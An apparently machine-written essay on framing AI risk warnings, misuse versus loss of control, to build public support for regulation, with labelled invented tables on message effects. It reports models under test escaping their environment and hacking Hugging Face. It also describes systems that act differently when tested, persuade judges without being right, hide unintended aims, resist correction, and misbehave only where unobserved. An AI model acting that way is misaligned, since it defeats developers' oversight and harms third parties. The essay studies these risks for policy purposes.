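# Tailoring AI risk messages to what listeners already fear: effects on public support for regulation

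## Two kinds of warning about AI, and what it means to tailor one

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe one of two dangers. One is that people will use AI to do harm, for example by asking a chatbot to help them make a biological weapon. The other is that AI systems will do things nobody intended and people will be unable to stop them. Scientists, campaign groups and the heads of AI companies have warned of both. People feared terrorists, hackers and biological weapons long before chatbots existed, but most know the idea of machines escaping human control from science fiction. Anyone who wants voters or legislators to support AI regulation therefore has to decide which danger to talk about, and whether to tailor that choice to the listener.

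### Misuse, loss of control and alignment

*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists fraud, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as forms of misuse. For example, general-purpose AI systems, the kind behind ChatGPT, can provide expert-level details about pathogens and laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests, to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

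*Loss of control* means AI systems pursuing aims nobody intended, in ways people cannot stop or correct. A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed-off environment with limited internet access. Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) that the models used a large amount of computing power to find a way onto the open internet. They then picked a target themselves, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into it to get help with the test.

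The essay *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes a technology reporter, Sam Schechner, who called this one of the first real-world cases of a "loss-of-control scenario". The label overstates what happened, because Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and here Hugging Face noticed the intruder and OpenAI soon acknowledged it. They say a full loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine human oversight, tends to do so, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, which makes loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour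 in time.

*Alignment* means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The models that broke into Hugging Face were misaligned because they did something their developer did not want. But a model that guides a terrorist through a recipe may be doing exactly what its user intends, and making it follow that user's intentions more reliably would make matters worse. The two dangers can overlap, since a person could order an AI system to escape oversight. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed that the field drop the distinction.

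### Why loss of control is harder to convey

A misuse message, a warning about what people could do with AI, matches what many listeners already believe. The FrameWorks Institute, a US organisation that studies how the public reasons about social issues, held two-hour interviews with 25 Americans. Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) report in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* that interviewees expected AI to do damage only if some designer or user decided to "be evil", and that they thought of regulation as a curb on "bad actors". Twenty-five interviews cannot establish how common a belief is, and these took place before ChatGPT was released. Still, anyone who reasons this way will need little explanation of a warning that terrorists could use chatbots.

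A loss-of-control message warns about what AI systems themselves could do. It has no villain, so the listener has to follow an argument, which begins with how developers make AI. In traditional software, an engineer writes instructions line by line, and when the program does something odd, someone can look for the faulty line. Developers of modern AI train a model instead. They feed it very large amounts of text, images or other data, and whenever it makes a mistake, an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. Nobody writes a rule for each thing the model will later do, and inspecting the connections gives little insight into why the model behaves as it does.

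Training can also teach an AI system something its developers didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, but nobody could have known this from its results while the coin stayed there. In another experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at persuading the people judging them but weren't right any more often.

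Finally, the listener has to see how the kind of error that is harmless in a game, such as an agent going to the wrong corner, becomes dangerous in a system that can plan, write code and use the internet. Such a system may pursue its mistaken aim by means its developers would have forbidden. It may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case the developers will not find the problem before release.

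Many people disagree with the first step of this argument. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% gave the best answer, that they read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules. When asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% said it follows a prewritten script. If AI did follow rules or a script that somebody wrote, its bad behaviour would come from bad rules or a bad script, and the remedy would be to find whoever wrote them.

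Legislators can make the same assumption. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Some listeners assumed that if a system behaves a certain way, an engineer must have programmed it to. To prepare them for the topic of loss of control, she first used the slogan that AI is "grown, not built". Some people also assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

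In a pilot survey for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers asked 250 people to define AI. One theme in the answers was that AI needs human programming and design, and another was that it is sentient and autonomous. To counter the second idea, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tells advocates never to describe AI as having its own intentions. It says people who see AI that way are more likely to think humans cannot govern it. Fortune (2026) reported a related objection from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who wrote that phrases such as "going rogue" make controlling AI much harder.

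This advice conflicts with how many people phrase loss-of-control warnings. It is weaker evidence against the warning itself, because the messages in FrameWorks Institute's survey experiments were about how AI works and the bias in it, not about systems escaping control. The argument also doesn't require a machine with a mind. The agent that missed the coin had no wishes or grudges, and a speaker can explain what went wrong without implying that it did.

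### What counts as tailoring

Tailoring a warning about AI means choosing which danger to stress based on what a particular listener already fears. Health researchers use the word more broadly. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* distinguishes targeting, which aims at a group with a shared characteristic, from tailoring, which aims at an individual through personalisation, feedback and matched content. According to *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, some researchers count adding a person's name as tailoring, while others require a change in the information, such as giving arguments for eating fruit only to people who say they eat none. Choosing a danger to suit the listener changes the information, so it fits the stricter definition. An adviser can do this for one legislator, or an advertiser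 for an audience of police officers.

A message can change in many other ways while the danger it describes stays the same. *Get the message?*, a review of physical activity campaigns, distinguishes a message's content from its delivery. ControlAI's adviser, leticiagarcia, changed the delivery by using a different messenger. She expected that if she simply told parliamentarians that AI poses an extinction risk, they would ask how and doubt that a campaigner could answer. So she showed them a 2023 statement to the same effect, whose signatories included Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. FrameWorks Institute changed only the wording when it gave people one of five slightly different definitions of AI. Tone can vary separately, since a speaker can describe the same weapon calmly or with alarm.

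These differences affect how experiments should be read. Suppose a retired general delivers the misuse message and an unknown activist delivers the loss-of-control message. If the misuse message does better, the general may be the reason. Sending the misuse message to everybody is not tailoring either, however well it works. To test whether the fit matters, researchers have to learn what each person feared beforehand, then check whether a matching message moves that person more than a mismatched one.

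### Three strategies and one listener

A speaker who knows what a listener mainly fears, such as terrorism, can warn only about that danger, warn directly about loss of control, or use a stepped message, which starts with the familiar danger and then moves on to loss of control.

In the misuse message, the speaker explains that a small group with no training in biology could get guidance from an AI system on growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen, which used to require an expert. In the loss-of-control message, the speaker explains that harm could occur without any terrorist. A company might train a very capable system to complete difficult tasks, and the system might pursue one in a way nobody wanted, hide this from its testers and resist their attempts to correct it.

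| | Misuse message | Loss-of-control message |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener has to believe | Terrorists want such weapons; AI would give them real help; the need for materials and laboratory skill would not stop them | Training can leave a system with an aim nobody intended; tests can miss it; the system could act on it; people could fail to stop it |
| Safeguards that then seem natural | Filters that refuse dangerous requests; checks on who gets access; screening of DNA orders | Tests of alignment; incident reporting; limits on training |

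A listener who fears terrorism already holds the first belief in the misuse column. The other two are open to argument, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold attackers back. But both are ordinary questions about what a criminal could do. Fearing terrorism doesn't give the listener any of the beliefs in the loss-of-control column.

The safeguards differ too. Against a terrorist, it makes sense to block the request, check who is asking and cut off the ingredients. In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order cut off the ingredients by checking for dangerous genetic sequences before producing them. Such measures would do little about a system that acts on an unintended aim. No malicious customer asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, so a filter on customers' requests would have had no request to block. The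 natural response to that kind of failure is to examine the system and how its developer made it. ControlAI, for instance, wants to require developers to get a licence before training any model with more than 10^25 computing operations, and leticiagarcia argues that loss of control is the reason regulation has to cover the development of AI as well as its use.

Some safeguards serve both purposes. Incident reporting, as Bengio and colleagues define it, covers cases where a system has failed and cases where someone has misused it. Testing before release can serve both too, depending on the test. An examiner might check whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. A legislator who has heard only about terrorists could vote for mandatory testing with only the pathogen test in mind.

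A speaker using the stepped message would start with a risk the listener already fears and move to a less familiar one. Hacking suits this approach because it is a familiar crime, and OpenAI's models committed it without a hacker directing them. The speaker could begin with criminals who use AI to break into computers, move to the July incident, and then explain how training produces behaviour that nobody asked for. The listener may follow the whole argument, or may conclude that a better filter is enough.

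### What "support" can mean

When people claim that a message wins support, they can mean at least five different outcomes, and studies differ in which they measure. The first is whether the listener thinks the danger is real or serious. Another is whether the listener approves of regulation in general. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI. Giving that answer requires no sacrifice from respondents and doesn't commit them to any particular law.

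Approval of a specific rule is harder to win, because a rule has details and drawbacks. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), a poll by the nonprofit Fathom found that Americans want stronger oversight but are conflicted about how far regulation should go. Poll questions about specific rules also often include a reason for the rule. AIPI (2026), a US policy institute that polls on AI, told respondents that government experts would test advanced models before release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The answers show what people think of testing as a defence against misuse, but not what they would think of testing for loss of control.

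The fourth outcome is salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. A voter can believe that AI is dangerous, favour every rule a pollster describes, and still choose a candidate based on the price of housing. Parliamentarians also have limited attention, and leticiagarcia found them readier to engage when they could see that their constituents cared about the subject.

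The last outcome is action, such as writing to a representative, signing a statement or voting for a bill. When ControlAI asked the parliamentarians it had briefed to back its campaign in public, one in three did. That is a more demanding measure than agreement in a survey, although everyone in the sample had already accepted a meeting about the risks of AI. Few studies can observe such behaviour. Most measure only what people say straight after reading a message. Even then, a message can affect different outcomes differently, which is why FrameWorks Institute scored understanding of AI and support for policies separately in its experiments with 7,867 American adults.

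## Arguments for and against starting from what a listener already fears

A campaigner who warns a police chief about terrorists using AI, but not about AI escaping human control, assumes that the chief will accept this warning more readily and that whatever the chief then supports will make AI safer. The best arguments for starting with a familiar danger are about whether listeners will accept the warning. Critics worry more about what listeners will do with it and whether they will still trust the speaker afterwards.

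### Why a familiar danger may win more agreement

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for starting with familiar harms. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They draw first on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They also cite the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when we can relate it to our own lives. A parent can easily picture a child coming to harm through a chatbot, but nothing in the parent's life resembles machines taking over the world. They therefore conclude that campaigners should start with the harm to the child.

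They also explain why warnings of extinction might put people off. Reminders of death tend to make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe. Most people also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. They cite Google search data as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and that they have no direct experimental evidence that warnings about AI have these psychological effects.

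The argument applies better to threats to jobs and children, which the authors recommend talking about, than to bioweapons. A warning about an engineered plague also reminds listeners of death, so it should provoke the same defensiveness. Few listeners have any experience of bioterrorism, although nearly all remember the Covid pandemic. In the authors' message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did less well than those about jobs or children. Anyone who cites this research as a reason to talk about bioweapons is applying a conclusion about different harms.

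The news also changes which dangers come easily to mind. *The Day After*, a 1983 film, influenced opinion on nuclear weapons even though few people alive had seen one used. The authors think it worked because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, any danger from AI becomes easier to picture once something like it has happened. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in April 2026 the New York Times described chats in which ChatGPT explained how to spread a biological agent over a US city. Three months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so loss of control now has an example too, though misuse may still be easier to picture.

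A simpler argument for starting with the familiar danger is that listeners have fewer new beliefs to accept. A listener who fears terrorism already holds one of the three beliefs behind the misuse message, but none of the four behind the loss-of-control message. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that 80% of the people who accepted the earlier beliefs also accept each new one. Then 64% of listeners (0.8 × 0.8) would accept the misuse message and 41% would accept the loss-of-control message, even though no single step in theSecond message is harder.

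This calculation assumes that people check an argument step by step, and many don't. Trippenbach and colleagues quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that lots of people "believe what their friends believe". A legislator who accepts a warning because Nobel laureates signed it hasn't checked any of the steps. Who delivers the warning may matter more to that legislator than which danger it describes.

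### Whether rules against familiar harms carry over

Agreement about terrorists or chatbots is not enough for someone whose main concern is loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues respond with an argument about what they call "policy demand". They reason that public anger over everyday harms pushes AI up the political agenda, that politicians under pressure from many groups at once will act, and that the laws they pass can cover more than the harm that prompted them. If so, a campaign about everyday harms can also protect people from catastrophic ones.

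Their example is the suicides linked to chatbots. Legislators might respond by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. These rules would create inspectors, testing methods and legal powers that a government could later use to look for systems that deceive their testers. The authors compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. They offer the comparison as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a prediction.

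They also describe how the plan could fail. Legislators might settle for age limits on chatbots or a symbolic ban, which would calm the public without giving any regulator new abilities. Industry might portray the campaign as a moral panic. They therefore make their conclusion conditional on campaigners continuing to present each harm as evidence that AI as a whole needs governing. They make a stronger claim when they call mobilisation around everyday harms "necessary". Their own paper cites research showing that elites and institutions decide policy when the public pays little attention. Even if they are right that industry would usually win such contests, a rule could still pass without a popular movement.

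How much carries over also depends on the harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 50 experts, who regarded safeguards inside AI models as necessary but insufficient. They favoured several layers of defence, including screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks and preparing for an attack that gets through. These measures could save many lives in a pandemic but would do little against loss of control over AI. Another option in the document, a government programme that tests new models quickly and repeatedly, would carry over much better. A campaigner who hopes a bioweapons message will build demand for policy would do well to ask for the testing programme by name.

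### When a warning becomes a reason to race

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has described how a warning about AI can backfire. The speaker wants to explain that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The speaker starts with AI's power, because the danger makes little sense to someone who doubts that power. But the power is also easier to grasp than the danger, so the listener may conclude that AI is enormously important and that the right country should build it first.

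Karnofsky calls this way of thinking the competition frame, in which the main question is who leads. In his caution frame, the main worry is that a race could leave everybody worse off, because the winner might build a system that turns on its makers or use one to seize power. People in the competition frame tend to want faster development and a tougher line against rival countries, while people in the caution frame want more time and more cooperation between those countries.

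He says he has watched this happen in several important cases but gives no specifics, so outsiders cannot check how common it is. He is especially concerned about people in national security, whom he sees as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. They are also an obvious audience for a message about weapons.

Whom the message presents as the threat probably affects which response the listener favors. If the threat is a lone terrorist, building a more powerful chatbot sooner does little to stop him, and the listener is more likely to think about who should have access. If the threat is a hostile government, racing against it seems natural. But an accurate message about misuse will often have to mention governments. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.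 *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company linked significant research of this kind to "state actors of concern".

Karnofsky prefers the message that an AI system could harm the people who built it. This gives listeners a reason not to rush, because building the system first wouldn't protect them from it. But listeners can understand this risk and still think about competition with a rival. When an interviewer asked US Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

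### What filters leave untouched

Another objection is that people who worry about misuse will support remedies for misuse, which don't prevent loss of control. Even for misuse, the most familiar remedy addresses only part of the problem. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that people use "misuse" to mean two quite different threats.

One threat is that weak actors gain dangerous abilities. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to produce biological weapons and failed, but a similar group with help from AI might succeed. Shlegeris considers this threat grave only where AI helps attackers much more than defenders. The other threat is that powerful actors gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government could use AI to stage a coup and then watch every citizen, or the head of an AI company could try to become a dictator.

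Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, works against the cult because its members have to use whatever model a company offers them. It doesn't work against the head of the company, who can order his staff to produce a version that never refuses, or against a government, which might take the model over. Protection against theft doesn't stop them either, since neither needs to steal anything. For these cases, Shlegeris recommends transparency, so that a small group cannot act in secret, and controls on what insiders can do.

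One reply to Shlegeris was that refusals would at least inconvenience a company head, who would need access to a version without them. A company could have strict procedures for granting that access. This is a fair point, but the procedures are then the obstacle, and refusal training matters only because it makes the company head go through them. A speaker who tells an audience that filters deal with "misuse" is still promising too much. Filters do almost nothing for listeners who mainly fear an overbearing government.

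Such filters can do even less about loss of control, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Some remedies for misuse could make loss of control harder to notice. If a company considers a model too dangerous to release to the public, its own staff can still use it to develop the next one. The forecaster Eli Lifland has warned that this widens the gap between the systems inside companies and the ones everybody else can see. Outsiders would then get less warning of a problem.

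Starting from an existing fear could make listeners complacent. A listener who has heard only about the threat from terrorists may judge progress by whether chatbots refuse to help terrorists. Companies can improve these refusals and easily demonstrate the improvement. The listener could then conclude that AI has become safe and lose interest in further rules, even though a model that reliably refuses to discuss pathogens may still have picked up an unintended aim during training. Karnofsky describes a similar sequence in which alarming misbehaviour by AI systems leads developers to train them better, incidents become rare and people relax, although the systems have learned to misbehave only where nobody will catch them.

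The weak point in the complacency argument is its assumption that listeners who support filters will lose interest in limits on training. Someone can consistently support both, and a legislator who has already passed one AI law might find a second one easier. The experiments on crowding out bear on whether people actually lose interest.

### One warning for both dangers

Richard Ngo's argument in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* would remove the need to choose between a message about misuse and one about loss of control. As long as AI is a tool, a person does the harm with the AI's help. Once AI acts as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself, a person misuses it by giving it a goal and letting it work. Although they got their goals differently, an agent with a criminal's goal and one with a goal nobody intended may then do much the same things, such as breaking into computers and hiding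 the traces.

Recent crimes partly fit this description. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. One criminal group used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Some attackers were individuals who would have needed a skilled team a year earlier, which is the spread of dangerous abilities that Shlegeris has in mind.

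Ngo also thinks that work on misuse overlaps with work on loss of control. A company that monitors its users for criminal behaviour builds much of what it needs to monitor the AI. Looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted to make a model misbehave, is much like looking for a model that will suddenly change its behaviour because of how it was trained. If he is right, the policy-demand argument becomes more plausible, because money spent against misuse would also buy some protection against loss of control.

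He thinks who is acting matters more than whether a human or an AI started it. People usually discuss bioweapons as a terrorist problem, which suggests restricting open models (those anyone can download). But states have probably built the worst bioweapons. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so a listener who worries about states might prefer open models, which defenders could use too. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* cites two specialists, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who also complain that the field focuses too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist".

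Ngo instead proposes talking about a "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders don't have to know who is in charge of the group. A speaker could describe a terrorist cell to one listener and a law-breaking corporation to another, then recommend the same monitoring of AI agents to both. Ngo suspects that Democrats and Republicans fear opposite ends of this range, and he hopes that a single frame would keep the issue from becoming partisan.

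However, Ngo sets aside the criminal's request that starts the harm, and refusal training acts on that request. The threat of prison can deter a hacker but not a system that acts on an unintended aim. His definition also leaves out harm that involves no grab for power. OpenAI's models, for example, apparently attacked Hugging Face only to get help with a test. A speaker could reasonably ignore the distinction between criminal requests and unintended aims when describing what an agent might do, but would need it when explaining which rule would stop the agent.

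### What the speaker stands to lose

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, thinks that people who share this fear should say so. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he writes that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by a belief invites others to dismiss it. A speaker who privately expects everyone to die but asks only for something modest, such as the annual safety reports in California's failed bill SB 1047, may also seem "fishy" to listeners, who may suspect another motive, such as protecting large companies from competition. Soares concludes that playing down the main fear makes listeners trust the speaker less and draws attention away from the problem.

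Many of his supporting examples are private conversations, and he concedes that the failed bill fits the opposite conclusion equally well. His argument also applies only to people who are holding something back. A biosecurity researcher who mainly fears pandemics can talk about them sincerely. Someone who uses a stepped message hides little, as long as the conversation reaches loss of control. The objection applies most strongly to a campaigner who fears loss of control but, for tactical reasons, talks only about terrorists. If that campaigner is a good enough actor, listeners may never notice, and the objection is then more about honesty than effectiveness.

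Candid warnings can also arouse suspicion. After AI researchers and chief executives had warned that the technology could threaten humanity, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked in September 2026 whether this was "a ploy to hype AI powers ahead of an IPO valuation" (Portside, *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity*, 2026). She was asking whether the warnings were meant to raise the price of shares before they were first sold to the public, and she thought the truth was probably somewhere in the middle. This suspicion applies more to people who own part of an AI company than to campaigners, but a listener may not distinguish between them.

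Speakers can also lose credibility by claiming more about bioweapons than anyone has shown. If a campaigner states as fact that chatbots let amateurs build such weapons, and a biologist then tells the listener otherwise, the listener has a reason to doubt the campaigner's less familiar warnings too. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* is an early complaint that policy papers were making overconfident claims about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and citing studies that did not support them. One commenter on the post agreed that strong claims need evidence, but thought it fair to make them before researchers had time to do studies, so that people would notice the possible risk.

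Researchers have since done such studies, with mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others also had AI models from mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger benefit on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer, with novices who had AI 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

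Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the notebooks and conversations of participants in the laboratory trial. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Bad advice from the models explains some failures that others had attributed to poor manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

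Experts worry that AI could help someone develop a bioweapon, but they aren't certain. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases this risk or will within two to three years. But Anthropic described its own five cases as evidence "not of the imminence" of biological threats from its models, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that many of the most serious pathways "remain speculative".

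A speaker can still give a strong warning without exaggerating. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a scenario in which the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Even at the higher rate, no such epidemic would start in 99 years out of 100, but the increase would cause an average of about 12,000 extra deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, and outside reviewers who arrived at similar figures were uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that company tests are not strong evidence that amateurs can build bioweapons with AI, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions anyway. This evidence supports a warning about "a small and growing chance of a terrible epidemic". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it is a distortion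 to claim that bioweapons are cheap and easy to make.

Loss-of-control warnings carry a similar risk. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount predictions of catastrophe because companies keep releasing new systems and no catastrophe follows. A speaker who avoids bioweapons to stay credible can still lose credibility by confidently predicting extinction.

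### An invented example with two rules

People who agree on how listeners react could still disagree about which message works better, because they may want different rules. Suppose one group hears a message about misuse and a similar group hears one about loss of control. Researchers then ask both groups whether they support compulsory filters on dangerous requests and legal limits on training very capable models. The message that raises support for filters more may not be the one that raises support for training limits more.

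| | Misuse message | Loss-of-control message |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners who accept the message | 60% | 40% |
| Share of those who back filters | 80% | 60% |
| Share of those who back limits on training | 30% | 70% |
| All listeners who accept the message and back filters | 48% | 24% |
| All listeners who accept the message and back limits | 18% | 28% |

Each figure in the bottom rows is the share of listeners who accept a message multiplied by the share of those listeners who support the policy. For example, 80% of the 60% who accept the misuse message is 48% of all listeners. The misuse message produces twice as much support for filters as the loss-of-control message, which produces about one and a half times as much support for limits. A campaigner who wants filters should choose the misuse message, and one who wants limits should choose the loss-of-control message. If a rule needs majority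 support to pass, filters come close with the misuse message, at 48%, but limits fall well short with either message, at 18% and 28%.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result for limits. If the policy-demand argument is right and half of those who accept the misuse message come to support limits, that message produces 30% support, more than the loss-of-control message. The misuse message would also produce more support if only a quarter of listeners accepted the loss-of-control message, since 70% of 25% is less than 18%. The result for filters is less sensitive to the assumptions, but exaggeration could reverse it. If listeners noticed the speaker overstating the evidence and fewer than 30% accepted the misuse message as a result, its support for filters would fall below 24%.

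The table also leaves out people who reject a message, although some of them might support a rule for other reasons. If 30% of those who reject the misuse message favour limits anyway, but the loss-of-control message annoys those who reject it so much that none of them do, total support for limits would be 30% after the misuse message and 28% after the loss-of-control message.

A stepped message might win more support than either, if enough people follow it to the end. Suppose 60% of listeners accept the part about misuse, and half of these go on to accept loss of control and then back the two rules at the rates in the loss-of-control column. Support would be 42% for filters and 30% for limits. If only a third go on, support for limits drops to 26%, and a speaker who wants limits would do better to start with loss of control. All these figures give the same weight to a listener who would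 write to a legislator and one who would only tick a box, so a message with fewer supporters could still produce more letters.

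## What research on other subjects shows about tailored and frightening messages

The numbers in that example are made up, but psychologists and political scientists have studied the effects of tailored and frightening messages on subjects such as smoking, volunteering and immigration. Tailoring usually helps a little, and its benefit appears largest when the tailored message is compared with a badly chosen one. Frightening messages work better when listeners also hear about something that would reduce the danger.

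### How much a matched message adds

The meta-analysis *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) statistically combined the results of 702 experiments on about 206,000 people. The experiments tested messages that matched people's motivations against other persuasive messages. For example, someone who volunteers in order to meet people might read about networking, while someone with altruistic goals reads about the benefits to society.

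Matched messages were more persuasive by an average of r = 0.20, where 0 means that matching made no difference. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a matched message was more persuaded than about 66% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. Results varied so widely that, according to the estimates, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a clear backfire (−0.20 or lower) to a very large benefit (above 0.50). Almost two thirds of the experiments used students, and the benefit shrank over time.

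The benefit also depended on what matched messages were compared with. Their advantage was 0.30 over messages that conflicted with people's motivations, but only 0.17 over generic messages. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the studies, but part of the 0.30 advantage is probably due to conflicting messages being less effective than generic ones.

These figures may not apply to a listener's fears. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues count goals, values and concerns as motivations, but not beliefs about how likely something is. A police chief's overriding concern with protecting the public from violence is therefore a motivation that a message can match, but a belief that a terrorist attack is likely is not. Earlier meta-analyses, mostly of health messages tailored to beliefs, past behaviour or demographic traits, found average effects of only 0.06 to 0.10. A campaigner may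 therefore gain more by finding out what a listener wants to protect than by asking which disaster the listener expects.

### Arguing from the listener's own values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values the listener already holds, even if the speaker supports it for other reasons. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) tested this with arguments for environmental protection. Such arguments usually stress harm and care, which appeal more to American liberals than to conservatives. When the researchers instead stressed purity by describing pollution as contamination, the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

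This technique keeps the same danger but changes the reason given for caring about it. A speaker could tell a conservative that uncontrolled AI threatens a nation's ability to govern itself, and tell a liberal that companies are exposing everyone to a risk nobody agreed to. Both listeners would hear about loss of control. So if tailoring works, a campaigner could benefit from it without switching to a different danger, such as bioweapons.

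Reframing can backfire when a message reaches people it wasn't tailored to. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, showed political appeals to 1,101 American adults. Appeals to the other side's values hurt persuasion more than appeals to a person's own values helped it. The researchers suggest that a neutral message may sometimes be the better choice. The risk is small when an adviser speaks privately with one legislator, but a speech written for conservatives will also reach liberals.

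Messages may change people's opinions more easily than their behaviour. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, describes the evidence on behaviour as "mixed".

### The baseline problem

Sending everyone the same well-chosen message is cheaper than tailoring and avoids mistakes about who fears what. Tailoring is therefore worth the trouble only if it works better than the best single message, and a study that compares it with no message at all provides very little evidence of that.

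Suppose 60% of an audience mainly fears terrorism and 40% mainly distrusts technology companies. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each message adds to support for compulsory testing of AI models.

| | Fear terrorism (60%) | Distrust companies (40%) | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the misuse message | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Everyone gets the loss-of-control message | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |
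| Each group gets the message that suits it | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Each group gets the other message | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |

Tailoring adds 7.2 points more than sending no message, 3.4 more than the swapped messages, and only 0.4 more than sending everyone the misuse message. If the campaigner misjudges a fifth of each group, tailoring adds only 6.5 points over no message, which is less than sending everyone the misuse message would add.

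Tailoring helps more when groups respond very differently to the same message. If the misuse message had no effect on people who distrust companies, sending it to everyone would add 4.8 points, and a perfectly tailored campaign would add 1.5 times as much.

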